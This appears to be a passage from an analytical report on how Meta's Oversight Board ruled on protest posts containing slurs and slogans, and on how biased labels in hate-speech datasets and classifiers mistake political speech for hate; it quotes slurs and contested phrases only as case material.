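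Moderators had much less information to judge from in *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, a 2025 Oversight Board ruling. In January 2025, shortly before a large march against President Javier Milei's government, the poet posted the poem on Instagram as a carousel of eight text images. In the second image, the poet suggests that readers may feel unaffected because they are not a "puto, trava, woman, retiree or a student". The first two words are slurs for gay men and trans women. Later the poet promises to march for those who stay at home.

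Meta's automated systems flagged the second image of a poem posted as a series of images, but missed the fourth, which also used one of the slurs. No user had complained. A moderator who saw only the flagged image ruled that it broke the hateful-conduct policy and removed it, which left the poem incomplete. A second reviewer upheld the decision. Meta reversed it after the Oversight Board selected the case, and the Board found that the poem qualified for the exceptions for condemning hate and for using a slur in an empowering way.

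The Oversight Board said it had been "virtually impossible" for the reviewer to reach the right answer from one image. The poem's meaning is not obvious even with all eight images. Meta read the poem as condemning the government by using the language of anti-gay rhetoric. The Board thought it also condemned people who are comfortable using reclaimed slurs but will not march for the people those words describe. The Board conceded that the poem did not fit neatly into any one exception. A classifier trained to detect explicit condemnation of a slur would not detect any in this poem.

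Mistakes of this kind have continued. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists a 2026 bundle of five removed posts in which people used slurs about themselves or in a positive sense. The Board handled them as summary cases, a format it uses when Meta reverses its decision after the Board selects a case.

### A slur in a chant

The Oversight Board's *Colombia protests* deals with a 22-second video that a regional news outlet shared on Facebook in May 2021, during nationwide protests. Marchers behind a banner reading "SOS COLOMBIA" sing to President Iván Duque about his tax reform, call him a son of a bitch, and tell him "deja de hacerte el marica en la tv", which Meta, then called Facebook, translated as "stop being the fag on tv". Fewer than five users reported the post. A human reviewer removed it because "marica" was on the company's list of banned slurs,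 and another reviewer upheld the removal.

In Colombia the word can also mean "dude" or "idiot", but the Board declined to rely on those meanings to defend the post. It reasoned that casual use of a homophobic word can still harm gay people by associating them with something negative. It agreed with Meta that the post broke the rule on its face and that none of the listed exceptions applied.

The Oversight Board ordered Meta to restore the post even though it broke the company's rules. It relied on the newsworthiness allowance, which lets Meta keep up a violating post when the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. The marchers used the slur once in a chant about the president's policies, at an important moment in the country's politics, and the person who shared the video was supporting the protest, not attacking gay people. The reviewers could not apply the allowance themselves. They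 could have referred the post to Meta's policy team but did not. No member of the Board dissented, though a minority would have added that the removal also violated the right to peaceful assembly.

A classifier that flagged the video for a banned slur would have applied Meta's rule correctly, but removing the video would still have been wrong, so the case does not fit the usual definition of a false positive. A dataset with one label per post cannot record both that the video contains a banned slur and that it should stay up. Labeling the chant hateful trains a model to flag protest footage, while labeling it harmless trains the model to treat the slur as acceptable.

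### "Death to" or "down with"

The Iranian case began with a complaint of hate speech but is about a threat. In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon in which the beard of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, formed a fist gripping a chained woman. The Farsi caption used the phrase "marg bar" against the "anti-women Islamic government" and its "filthy leader Khamenei". "Marg bar" literally means "death to", but Iranians have long chanted it at protests to mean "down with".

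According to the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023), another user reported the post as hate speech, but a moderator removed it under the separate rule on violence and incitement. Meta barred the author from posting for seven days and from taking part in groups for 30. Its automated systems closed the author's appeal without anyone reading it.

The moderator had followed instructions. Meta generally allows people to write "death to" somebody, treating it as hyperbole, but its confidential guidance made an exception for certain categories of high-risk people, including heads of state. Moderators had to remove any post that used the phrase against someone in those categories, regardless of its other content. A simple program that applied this rule correctly would also remove the cartoon.

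After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the post as newsworthy but maintained that it broke the rule. By then the National Day of Hijab and Chastity, the occasion for that month's protests, had passed. The Board ruled, with no recorded dissent, that the post had never broken the rule because in context the slogan was political rhetoric, not a credible threat. Meta had taken much the same view earlier, when it temporarily allowed the slogan during Iranian protests in 2019 and 2021 and around the 2021 election, but it made no such exception in 2022.

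The Oversight Board did not treat "marg bar" as harmless in every context. A slogan's target, language and timing can each change whether it should be removed. "Marg bar Salman Rushdie" would be far more dangerous, the Board said, because the novelist is under a fatwa and had recently survived an attempt on his life. It also thought that posts saying "death to" a politician in English would need to be removed quickly during an event like the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Politicians were in physical danger that day, and English speakers do not commonly use the phrase as a political slogan.

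Meta accepted in its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader*, that the slogan was integral to political speech in Iran and unlikely to cause physical harm by itself. According to Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests*, the Board later counted about 30% more Instagram posts with the slogan than before the ruling, but found no significant change in Facebook groups and pages. The Instagram increase suggests that the ruling had some effect, but it cannot show how many posts Meta had been removing wrongly, since people may also have used the slogan more often.

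Platforms can also remove political posts under rules other than those on hate speech. In the Oversight Board's *Press Release by the Oromo Liberation Front* (2026), two users shared a statement by an Ethiopian party that advocates self-determination for the Oromo people. Meta removed both posts under its rule on dangerous organisations, and the Board overturned both removals. A study that counted only hate-speech errors would leave out both posts and the Iranian cartoon.

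### From the river to the sea

The phrase "From the river to the sea" refers to the land between the Jordan and the Mediterranean, which covers Israel and the Palestinian territories it occupies. The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024) covers three items that Facebook users published in November 2023, after Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October and the start of Israel's military campaign in Gaza:

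- A comment with the phrase as a hashtag, alongside "#DefundIsrael" and hearts in the colours of the Palestinian flag. Four users reported it.
- An image of watermelon slices spelling out the phrase, with the words "Palestine will be free". It had about 8 million views, and 937 users reported it.
- A Canadian community organisation's statement, which a page administrator reshared. It supported Palestinians of all faiths, condemned "Zionist Israeli occupiers" and ended with the phrase. One user reported it.

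People, not classifiers, reported the posts. Meta's systems closed most of the reports without human review. Moderators reviewed some of the reports about the watermelon image and found no violation. Users who wanted the posts removed then appealed to the Board, calling the phrase antisemitic, a call for genocide or support for terrorism.

The Board unanimously agreed that none of the posts broke the rules on hate speech, violence and incitement, or dangerous organisations. The posts expressed solidarity with Palestinians, did not call for violence or exclusion, and did not mention Hamas. The members disagreed, however, about the phrase itself.

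A majority of Meta's Oversight Board held that "From the river to the sea" has no single meaning. Hamas included the phrase in its 2017 charter, and some people use it to call for the violent destruction of Israel. But Palestinians were using it decades before Hamas existed, and others use it to demand equal rights or a ceasefire. The majority would remove a post based on what accompanies the phrase, such as "go back to Poland" or a picture of a paraglider, which recalls the 7 October attackers.

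A minority wanted Meta to presume that the phrase glorifies Hamas unless the post clearly shows otherwise. They argued that the attack had changed what the phrase conveys, so its earlier ambiguity no longer justified allowing it. The majority and the minority would treat most posts alike, including these three. They disagree about posts that contain only the phrase, which doesn't show what the author meant. The majority would leave such posts up, while the minority would take them down.

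Evidence about how the phrase is typically used could help choose between the two defaults, but the Oversight Board had little. Researchers it commissioned found 82,082 uses of the English phrase in public Facebook posts in the months after the attack, against 1,400 in the six months before it. They found none that explicitly called for the death of Jews or supported the attack. But their tool could not show posts that Meta had already removed, which would include the worst ones. Meta had reviewed posts with the hashtag and found only a handful of violations, all for reasons other than the phrase. Both findings favour the majority, but Meta's is stronger evidence because it concerns violations directly.

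The majority went further and said that Meta should not even use the phrase as a signal to send posts for review. A review removes nothing if the reviewer gets it right, but reviewers can repeatedly get the same post wrong. In the Cuban, wampum belt and Argentine cases, automated systems flagged posts that the Board later cleared, and human reviewers sided with the flag in all eight reviews. Eight reviews in hand-picked cases cannot establish an error rate, but they make the majority's position more reasonable.

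### A fake councillor and a real attack

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a short AI-generated deepfake of a Labour councillor in Scotland. The fake councillor says refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women, because white people do that too". The video was part of an album with a photograph of the real councillor and other women at a protest against the far right. Meta left the post up. On 17 September 2026, in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove it as hate speech.

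Two people, including the councillor, reported the video for bullying. Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review, and nobody at the company reviewed the appeals. When the Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rules because it accused only some refugees.

The majority found that the video accused refugees as a group of serious crime and sexual violence, which the hateful-conduct policy prohibits. A minority thought the video targeted the councillor's supposed opinions, not refugees, and that political speech deserves a higher threshold for removal. Under the misinformation rule, most members would have given the video a "High Risk AI" label, while others preferred a milder label or removal. The bullying rule did not require removal, because the councillor is a public figure.

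Grammar gives Meta's reading some support. In the same sentence, "white people do that too" obviously does not mean that all white people are rapists, so "they" need not mean all refugees. The majority's position is even harder to defend given the Cuban case, in which the Board read a flat statement about "Cuban men" as limited by its context. Here it read an ambiguous "they" as covering all refugees. The rulings are consistent only if purpose matters more than grammar. The Cuban woman insulted men to get them to join a protest, whereas whoever made the deepfake invented a sentence that treats rape by refugees as an accepted fact and attributed it to someone who defends them.

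The sentence appears to welcome refugees, so a classifier that relies on hostile wording could easily miss it. The transcript alone would not show that the councillor never said it. The clue was that the sound in the video did not quite match her face.

The Board sometimes allows posts that are hostile to a protected group. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes* reports a 2025 ruling on two videos that users had reported for hate speech and harassment. In one, a woman confronts a trans woman in a bathroom and asks why she should be allowed to use it. The other shows a trans woman winning a race. The Board agreed with Meta that both could stay up. This ruling went against supporters of trans rights, as the one on the river slogan went against supporters of Israel.

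### The facts that decided the cases

The Board considered factors from the Rabat test in the Cuban, Iranian and "From the River to the Sea" rulings. Seven kinds of fact mattered most across all the cases above.

| Deciding fact | Where it mattered | Does the text of the post supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Colombia, Iran, the deepfake | Usually, though members disagreed about whom the deepfake attacked |
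| Purpose of a quoted or reclaimed word | Wampum belt, Argentina | Yes, if the reader sees the whole post |
| Literal or rhetorical meaning | Cuba, Iran, the river slogan | Partly: the surrounding words give clues |
| Local usage | Cuba, Iran; considered but not decisive in Colombia | No |
| Speaker | Cuba, Iran, the river slogan | Rarely: it may take the account's profile and history |
| Moment | Cuba, Colombia, Iran; the river minority's main argument | Partly: a hashtag or banner may name the event |
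| Freedom to dissent in the country | Cuba, Colombia, Iran | No |

Some of the missing facts are easier to provide than others. A model could learn local usage in advance, given enough posts in Farsi to learn that "marg bar" often means "down with", and enough from Cuba to learn that "rat" means a coward. Whether it has information about the speaker depends on which fields the platform passes to it with the post.

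The timing of a post is harder for a classifier to take into account. A training set from June 2022 could not have included the death that made the Cuban video urgent in July. If the minority in the "From the River to the Sea" decision is right, the slogan's meaning changed in a single day, and every label annotators had given it before then became unreliable. A platform would have to update the classifier with information about such events as they happen, or send the posts to people who follow the news in that country.

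## How protest tweets are labelled as hateful

The annotators who build training data usually see only the text, and they label thousands of tweets. The Oversight Board, by contrast, can ask regional experts what a word means before it rules on a post. The annotators' labels affect far more posts than any single Board ruling, because a classifier learns from them how to separate hate from political opinion. If annotators label hostile political opinion as hate, the classifier will too, and testing it against the same labels will count those mistakes as correct.

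Several research teams have built datasets of English tweets about a single movement. *TweetBLM* (Kumar and Pranesh, 2021) covers Black Lives Matter, and *#MeTooMA* (Gautam, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) covers MeToo, the campaign against sexual harassment and abuse. *Analyzing the Dynamics of Climate Change Discourse on Twitter* (Shiwakoti, Thapa and colleagues, 2024) presents ClimaConvo, which covers climate change and activist movements such as the Fridays for Future school strikes.

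| | TweetBLM | MeTooMA | ClimaConvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to July 2020 | October to December 2018 | January to December 2022 |
| Tweets | 9,165 | 9,973 | 15,309 |
| Annotators | Five male students aged 20 to 25 | Three specialists in clinical psychology and gender studies | Four experienced annotators |
| Tweets with a hate label | 3,084 (34%) | 700 (7%) | 1,277 (8%) |
| Agreement on hate | Not reported | 0.78 | 0.70 |

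The teams searched for tweets in different ways and defined hate differently, so the 34% for TweetBLM does not mean that tweets about Black Lives Matter were four or five times as hateful as the others.

### Searching by hashtag

Kumar and Pranesh searched for tags such as #BLM, #JusticeForGeorgeFloyd and #BlueLivesMatter, the slogan of a pro-police counter-campaign. They say they used these tags to find "hate speech specific tweets", although most of the tags are Black Lives Matter slogans. They kept only tweets from accounts with more than 150 followers, to screen out bots.

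For MeTooMA, the researchers extracted typical phrases from 500 posts on online support forums for abuse survivors, and the annotators cut these to 75 search terms, including #TimesUp and "believe survivors". They searched in 16 countries where interest in MeToo was high, and about half of the final tweets came from India. The ClimaConvo team combined general tags such as #climatechange with activist ones such as #climatestrike and #extinctionrebellion.

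Searches like these mostly find tweets that support the movement. MeTooMA and ClimaConvo both label tweets by stance (supportive, opposed or neutral towards the movement). Supportive tweets outnumber opposing ones by about four to one in MeTooMA and six to one in ClimaConvo.

The search terms also affect who gets attacked in the sample. People who use #climatestrike argue with politicians, energy companies, Greta Thunberg and one another. Someone abusing a Muslim neighbour has no reason to add the tag, so annotators reading climate tweets will see plenty of hostility, but little of it about race, religion or sex. Attacks on protected groups are probably more common in tweets about Black Lives Matter or MeToo, but annotators have to distinguish them from attacks on the movement.

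### The TweetBLM samples

Following a 2018 survey of the field, Kumar and Pranesh define hate as language that attacks or diminishes groups, or incites violence or hate against them, based on characteristics such as religion, descent, ethnic origin, sexual orientation "or other". Their non-hate class is for tweets that are neutral or do not demean the feelings of a person, group, community or culture. These definitions leave a gap for tweets that insult somebody's politics, which annotators must still put in one class or the other even though they attack none of the listed characteristics and are not neutral.

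The paper prints six sample tweets. Two of the non-hate samples are a slogan and a demand for justice. The other four are more revealing:

| Sample tweet, shortened or paraphrased | Label |
|---|---|
| Black Lives Matter "are a bunch of #terrorists", and Trump must win | Hate |
| Black Lives Matter members surrounded the house of a police officer's girlfriend and committed assault | Hate |
| Black Lives Matter are pawns of the Democrats, to whom their lives mean nothing | Hate |
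| "Trump supporters are seeding violence", including in Seattle and Portland | Non-hate |

Read narrowly, the definition supports the label on the tweet about Trump supporters but none of the three hate labels. Black Lives Matter is a movement, and the tweets with those labels attack it for its conduct or politics. The tweet about pawns comes closest to mentioning race, since "your lives" echoes the slogan and may address Black people in general, but it mostly attacks the Democrats.

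The hate labels could be justified if "or other" in the definition were read to include political allegiance. But Trump's supporters would then be a protected group as well, and the tweet accusing them of violence would need the same label as the tweet accusing Black Lives Matter members of assault. "Terrorists" is arguably a harsher word than "seeding violence", but that difference does not justify the label on the tweet about the officer's girlfriend, which reads like a news report. If the report was false, it was a lie about the movement, but still not hate speech under this definition.

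The labels make more sense if the annotators treated any attack on the movement as an attack on Black people. The paper encourages this by presenting the dataset as a resource on hate against the Black community while saying its tweets "target the Black Lives Matter movement". Six samples are too few to estimate how many of the 3,084 hate labels are wrong, but Kumar and Pranesh presumably chose them as clear examples, so the labels on harder tweets are unlikely to be better.

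### Swearing at men who doubt survivors

MeTooMA's guidelines divide hate into two kinds. Generalized hate targets a larger group by ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation, which is close to the usual definition of hate speech. Directed hate targets a particular person or entity, and its description in the guidelines does not mention a protected characteristic. The annotators labelled 281 tweets as generalized hate and 419 as directed hate.

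The example given of generalized hate is a tweet addressed to men who ask survivors why they did not speak up earlier. The writer tells these men they would have doubted and harassed the woman anyway, dares them to ask their own sisters the same question, and ends with a vulgar hashtag. The writer is rude to men who doubt survivors, not to men in general.

The sample tweet for directed hate reads as a man's account of being sexually assaulted by a drunk woman, with a complaint that nobody cares because he is male. The tweet contains an obscenity, but it is hard to identify a target of hate. If this reading is right, the annotators labelled as hateful the kind of disclosure that MeToo was meant to encourage.

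Gautam and colleagues also listed the words that most distinguish each class. Swear words top the list for directed hate. The list for generalized hate includes "predators", which the researchers say people often use for those accused of sexual misconduct. These lists cannot show who wrote the tweets or whether the labels were wrong, but they are consistent with the sample tweets, in which swearing and accusations by people on the survivors' side are labelled as hate.

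### Two definitions of climate hate

In 2024 a research workshop used ClimaConvo for a competition in detecting hate speech. *Stance and Hate Event Detection in Tweets Related to Climate Activism* (Thapa, Rauniyar and colleagues, 2024) defined hate speech for the competition as communication that explicitly attacks an individual or group for "inherent characteristics, such as gender, religion, or race".

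Shiwakoti and colleagues asked annotators to mark language that "conveyed hateful sentiments or offensive content" and not to mark strong disagreement without offensive language. This rule does not require the language to target a protected characteristic. The task organisers changed the definition but kept the labels, so the 23 teams that submitted hate-speech results were predicting labels that did not match the definition in the task description.

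The targets show how far apart the two definitions are. Annotators judged 999 of the 1,277 hate tweets to be directed at someone in particular:

- 804 at individuals, such as politicians and activists
- 151 at organisations
- 44 at communities, meaning social, ethnic or cultural groups

Some of the tweets about individuals may attack them for their race or sex, which would make those tweets hate speech under either definition. An organisation has no race or sex, so the 151 tweets about organisations fit the competition's definition only where the organisation is used to mean a people or a faith.

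The sample tweet for organisations complains that JICA, a Japanese government aid agency, and Sumitomo, a Japanese company, are trying to build a coal-fired power plant in Bangladesh. It adds, "Let's kick them out of the nation!" The hate label is doubtful under Meta's rule because the complaint is about a power plant and the tweet does not mention anyone's nationality. It is also doubtful under the annotators' own guideline because the tweet contains no offensive language. One could still defend the label because the tweet calls for expelling foreigners. If it said "Japanese people" instead of naming the two organisations, it would be a call for exclusion and would break Meta's rule.

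There were probably other cases like this. Shiwakoti and colleagues listed the five words most typical of hate against organisations, and four of them were "sumitomo", "jica", "corporation" and "logging". A model trained on these labels could learn that naming a company in a climate campaign is a sign of hate.

Political tweets by opponents of the movement are also labelled as hateful. The sample of hate against an individual is a tweet saying that Greta Thunberg is "brainwashing" teenagers about a problem that does not exist. The tweet is wrong about the climate and unkind to Thunberg, but it does not attack her for a protected characteristic. In the sample of undirected hate, the writer blames all of humanity, himself included, and says "I hate everyone!" Only one of the printed hate samples mentions a protected characteristic, in a jibe that climate change is a problem for "white people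 with certain hairstyles".

### What agreement measures

Researchers usually defend their labels by reporting how often annotators agreed. Raw agreement can mislead when hate is rare, because two people who almost never choose "hate" will agree on most tweets by accident. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For ClimaConvo, the annotators judged hate only in the 10,407 tweets they considered relevant to climate change, and 12.3% of those got a hate label. Two people choosing "hate" at random at that rate would agree on 78.4% of tweets: 1.5% where both chose "hate" and 76.9% where neither did. Kappa for hate was 0.70, so if it covers the relevant tweets, observed agreement was

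0.784 + 0.70 × (1 − 0.784) = 0.935

Annotators agreed on 93.5% of tweets, but most of these were tweets that none of them thought hateful. The same figures imply that when one annotator chose "hate", a second would have agreed about 74% of the time.

The 0.78 for MeTooMA is Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also corrects for chance. The MeTooMA annotators agreed less on hate than on anything else they labelled, while their agreement on stance, meaning which side a tweet is on, was 0.90. The ClimaConvo annotators also agreed more on stance (0.78) than on hate.

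Training can raise agreement between annotators without making their labels more accurate. In ClimaConvo's pilot phase, kappa for hate ranged from 0.49 to 0.64 between pairs of annotators. It rose to between 0.67 and 0.75 after the team revised the instructions and discussed disagreements, which taught the annotators to apply the same rule. Shiwakoti and colleagues say their high kappa supports the validity of the labels, but all four annotators could have agreed that the coal-plant tweet was hateful and still been wrong under the competition's definition.

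Kumar and Pranesh report no kappa for TweetBLM, but their procedure allows a rough estimate. Three annotators read each tweet, and at least two had to agree. With only two possible labels, two of the three always agree, so this step could not remove any tweets. Two other annotators then had to agree with each other, or the researchers deleted the tweet. The collection shrank from 11,029 tweets to 9,165. If disagreement between those two annotators accounts for all the deletions, they agreed on 83% of tweets, which gives a kappa a little over 0.6.

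The deletions are a bigger problem than the missing kappa. Tweets that divide annotators are likely to be on the border between opinion and hate. Platforms have to decide about such posts every day, but the 1,864 deleted tweets are missing from any training or testing done with TweetBLM.

### When opposition predicts the label

A classifier trained on loose labels can learn to detect stance. Suppose a hashtag search finds 1,000 tweets, 800 from a movement's supporters and 200 from its opponents. Twenty of the opponents' tweets attack Black people, and under a strict definition, only those 20 are hateful. If annotators also label as hate the 80 other opponents' tweets that attack the movement most harshly, half of the opponents' tweets and none of the supporters' will be labelled hateful.

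Under the loose labels, a program that flagged every opponent's tweet would catch all 100 tweets labelled hateful, with a precision of 50%. Under the strict labels, its precision would be 10%. A classifier trained on the loose labels may learn to use signs of opposition, such as #BlueLivesMatter, because they help predict the annotators' labels.

There is little published evidence linking stance to hate in the real datasets. Shiwakoti and colleagues remark that tweets denying climate change "often hint at hate", because some words, such as "white" and "german", are typical of both denial and certain kinds of hate. These two words are typical of tweets with the community label, but only 44 tweets have that label, so a few tweets could have produced the overlap. Gautam and colleagues compared the wording of the classes and did not count how often the same tweet had two labels. Opposition to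 MeToo correlated with both kinds of hate, at 0.06 to 0.07 on one measure and 0.31 to 0.34 on two others. But on two of the three measures, directed hate correlated about as strongly with support for MeToo (0.07 and 0.30) as with opposition to it (0.06 and 0.32). The link with opposition was clearly stronger only on the third measure.

MeTooMA and ClimaConvo record both stance and hate, so a researcher could compare the share of supporters' tweets labelled hateful with the share of opponents', then reread the hate-labelled tweets under a strict definition. TweetBLM has no stance labels, so someone would have to add them first.

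*MemeCLIP* (2024) introduces a similar dataset of 5,063 images with text about the LGBTQ+ movement, labelled for hate, target, stance and humour. Stance and hate are harder to separate in this dataset because the movement seeks equal treatment for people with a protected characteristic. "Take the Pride flag off the town hall" opposes the movement without attacking anyone, but much of the opposition is directed at gay and trans people themselves.

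### Politics as a category of hate

A Persian dataset shows that dropping the hashtags does not solve the problem. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) built *ParsHate* from 10,000 tweets in a general Twitter archive covering 2013 to 2022. They chose half at random and half from across the full range of scores from an existing hate classifier. Three native speakers labelled every tweet, and their agreement on hate had a kappa of 0.69. About 31% of the tweets were labelled hateful, and 76% of those had a political target.

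The annotators labelled as hateful a tweet mourning Mahsa Amini, whose death in police custody in 2022 set off protests across Iran. Its author calls the people responsible "bastards" and says it is unclear what they did to "this girl". The annotators gave the same label to a tweet that mocks former president Hassan Rouhani by joking about the key he used as a campaign symbol.

These labels follow the guidelines, which list political identification alongside religion, gender and ethnicity. They become false positives when someone uses them to train or test a classifier for a platform whose hate-speech rule doesn't cover political identification. Because Bokaei and colleagues recorded the targets, a user can remove the tweets labelled hateful for their political targets, but that would leave only about 730 of the roughly 3,100 hate tweets.

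Other recent datasets treat politics similarly. *BanTH* (Haider, Shifat and colleagues, 2024) contains 37,350 YouTube comments in Bangla written with Latin letters. More than 4,500 of the hateful ones date from the 2024 protests in Bangladesh over quotas for government jobs. Its guidelines count texts as hateful if they "attack, criticize, or promote hate" over political affiliation, and give the example "Their politics are destroying the country." *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) uses almost the same sentence, "Liberals are destroying our country!", as an example of hate aimed at a political ideology. By that standard, criticism common in election campaigns would be labelled as hate speech.

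The consequences are clearest in *ParsCN* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026), which pairs Persian hate speech with replies meant to counter it. It defines hate speech as discrimination based on ethnicity, religion or gender, yet its political category covers statements against the government, politicians or laws. One post labelled hateful protests that "they tore everyone to pieces because of a hijab" and calls the culprits savages. The suggested reply is to stop cursing. Another post complains that the police ignore calls for help but swarm over any party or public gathering, and the reply advises taking the matter to the relevant authorities. A chatbot trained on these pairs would treat such complaints from Iranian protesters as hate speech and tell them to calm down.

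Researchers can study anger about a protest without calling it hate. *Social Media Sentiments Analysis on the July Revolution in Bangladesh* (2025) presents 4,200 Bangla comments on the country's 2024 uprising, and its authors labelled each comment by sentiment. A comment expressing fury at the government would therefore be labelled negative rather than hateful.

### The annotators' own politics

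None of the three teams that studied Black Lives Matter, MeToo and climate activism reports its annotators' political views. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) shows why those views might matter. In the first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were, then answered questions about their own beliefs. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post was rated by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people. The researchers gave the raters no definition to follow because they wanted the raters' own impressions.

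In the first study, conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did, with a correlation of −0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores on a questionnaire about racist beliefs correlated more strongly with the ratings (−0.57). Conservatives also found harmless posts with swear words somewhat more offensive (0.17). In the second study, raters with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, but political leaning had no significant effect on these ratings. Conservatives rated posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The raters' race did not significantly affect how they judged the dialect.

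These results suggest that a mostly conservative team of annotators labelling tweets about Black Lives Matter would miss more hate against Black marchers and mark more of the marchers' own speech as hateful. The results do not show whether a mostly liberal team would mark too many attacks on the movement as hateful, because the posts studied were not about movements. Detailed guidelines might narrow the differences, since annotators would rely less on their own impressions.

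Five male students in their early twenties are a narrow group to decide what counts as hate in an American racial conflict, whatever their politics. MeTooMA's annotators specialised in gender studies, so they were better prepared to recognise misogyny, and they may also have sympathised with the movement. They labelled a tweet defending survivors as hateful, which sympathy cannot explain. The vulgar hashtag at the end of the tweet is a more likely reason.

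### Keeping the disagreement

Most of these teams settled disagreements by majority vote or discussion. Sap and colleagues argue that a majority vote is inadequate for a subjective judgement and that researchers should model how ratings vary between annotators. Suppose three of five annotators call "These marches are a disgrace" hateful. A majority vote gives it the same label as a post that all five called hateful. If the dataset keeps the votes, a classifier can learn to predict 0.6 for the first post and 1.0 for the second, and a platform can send the disputed post to a human reviewer.

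*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus from the University of California, Berkeley, in which each annotator answers ten graded questions about a comment as well as a yes-or-no question about hate. After an adjustment for how severe each annotator tends to be, the answers place the comment on a continuous scale from strong counter-speech to genocidal hate. If a parent quoted a racist at a march to condemn him, this scale would put the parent's post at the opposite end from the racist's words, while a dataset with two labels would at best class it as "not hate", along with neutral posts.

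Adjusting for each annotator's severity does not necessarily remove political bias. An annotator who is strict with the movement's opponents and lenient with its supporters can look average because the two habits cancel out. To find the bias, researchers would have to compare how each annotator rates tweets from the two sides.

Unlike Sap and colleagues, Bokaei and colleagues treat disagreement as something to resolve through guidelines and discussion. That is reasonable when a definition can settle the question, such as whether an aid agency has a race. Keeping every annotator's vote on the coal-plant tweet would not help if they had all voted the same way. The better remedy in such cases is a guideline that requires a protected characteristic and offers a separate label for posts that are only offensive, as Davidson and colleagues did in 2017.

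## What classifiers mistake for hate

A trained classifier identifies hate from the words, names, spellings and patterns of hashtag use that were more common in the hateful training posts than in the others. A false positive occurs when a harmless post has the same features, as protest posts often do.

Researchers have found causes for several kinds of false positive and tried to correct some of them. Most of their experiments used Wikipedia comments, general tweets or posts from far-right sites, so applying the results to protest posts is an extrapolation. The exceptions are two entries in the 2024 competition on climate activism, which used the ClimaConvo tweets.

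### Four negative words and a name

*JRC at ClimateActivism 2024* (Tanev, 2024) describes a system simple enough to run by hand. It labels a tweet as hate speech if it contains at least four words from a list of 4,783 negative English words. The list comes from sentiment analysis, which sorts texts into positive and negative. Tanev chose the cut-off of four by testing different values on the training tweets. Tanev also read through those tweets and added a few names that often appeared in the hateful ones to the list, including "Greta Thunberg".

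The system came 18th, with a macro F1 of 0.83. The winner scored 0.07 higher, and the 17th-place entry, which used a large language model, scored 0.01 higher. Averaged over the hateful and non-hateful classes, the system's precision was 0.92, among the best in the competition, and its recall was 0.78.

The paper prints examples of what the system classified as hate speech. One tweet asks why powerful men are so scared of Thunberg. Another mocks television presenters who attack her for attention, and predicts that people will remember her long after they forget one of her critics. A third blames "greed capitalism and stupidity" for the dying planet, and probably reached the cut-off because it contains the words "struggle", "greed", "stupidity" and "dying". None of the examples attacks anyone for a protected characteristic, and the first two defend Thunberg, whose name the system treated as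 a sign of hate.

A system that mistakes other speech for hate can still have high precision if the annotators made the same mistakes. Tanev reports that Thunberg's name helped the system find a substantial number of hateful tweets, and warns that this is peculiar to the competition's data. People usually name Thunberg whether they are abusing her or defending her. If the annotators labelled both kinds of tweet as hateful, her name would predict their labels very well even though it is a poor predictor of hate.

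The second entry gives a clearer example of how a bad label can teach a classifier a bad cue. *RACAI at ClimateActivism 2024* (Păiș, 2024) discusses a tweet that annotators labelled hateful. The tweet promises to explain why British politicians are reluctant to divest from fossil fuels, then ends with a string of hashtags. Păiș found nothing in the sentence to justify the label and attributed it to the hashtags, especially #Corruption and #ToryCorruption. Accusing a governing party of corruption does not break the hate-speech rules of Meta, YouTube or X, but training on this tweet pushes a classifier to treat the accusation as hate.

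The way campaigners format their tweets could even affect the classifier. Hateful tweets in the training data averaged 6.9 hashtags and 0.26 links, while the others averaged 4.9 hashtags and 0.83 links. A supporter's tweet with a slogan and ten campaign hashtags therefore looks slightly more hateful than one with a link to a news story. Păiș hoped to use such features to correct the mistakes of a BERT model. A decision tree combined BERT's predictions with those of a simpler word-frequency model and with counts of links, user mentions and hashtags. It scored 85.5, no better than BERT's 85.6.

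Names can also affect more sophisticated systems. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) tested a neural network that scored comments for toxicity, a broader category than hate speech that includes rudeness. It gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. They then replaced a "he" or "she" in each of 4,000 comments from Facebook, Reddit and the Fitocracy forums with the names of controversial public figures, and scored the results. Changing the name could flip the label of roughly 10% to 40% of the comments the model had classified as toxic, depending on the threshold. The names of politicians and actors tended to raise the score more than those of musicians and athletes.

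The experiment did not use protest posts, but it makes it plausible that a neural network would also learn to treat Thunberg's name as a warning sign. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest, but did not test, scoring each comment with many different names and averaging the results. This would protect Thunberg's defenders, but it would also discard information because, as the researchers point out, comparing someone to Hitler is not the same as comparing him to Gandhi.

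### Training data from one political side

A classifier also needs examples of harmless speech. If they all come from one political camp, the other camp's everyday vocabulary may appear mainly in the hateful examples, and the classifier will treat it as a sign of hate.

Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020), in *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, deliberately built politically biased datasets. They began with 15,567 German tweets, about a third of which annotators had labelled offensive. They kept the offensive tweets and replaced the rest with tweets from a left-wing network, a right-wing network or a politically neutral sample, matched by topic. To find the two networks, they chose seven accounts on each side, such as politicians, youth organisations and extremist groups, and looked for users who had retweeted at least four of the seven.

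With all the harmless tweets replaced, the classifier trained on neutral tweets had an F1 of 84.8%, the left-wing one 83.1% and the right-wing one 78.7%. The researchers also looked closely at two tweets that the classifiers had disagreed about:

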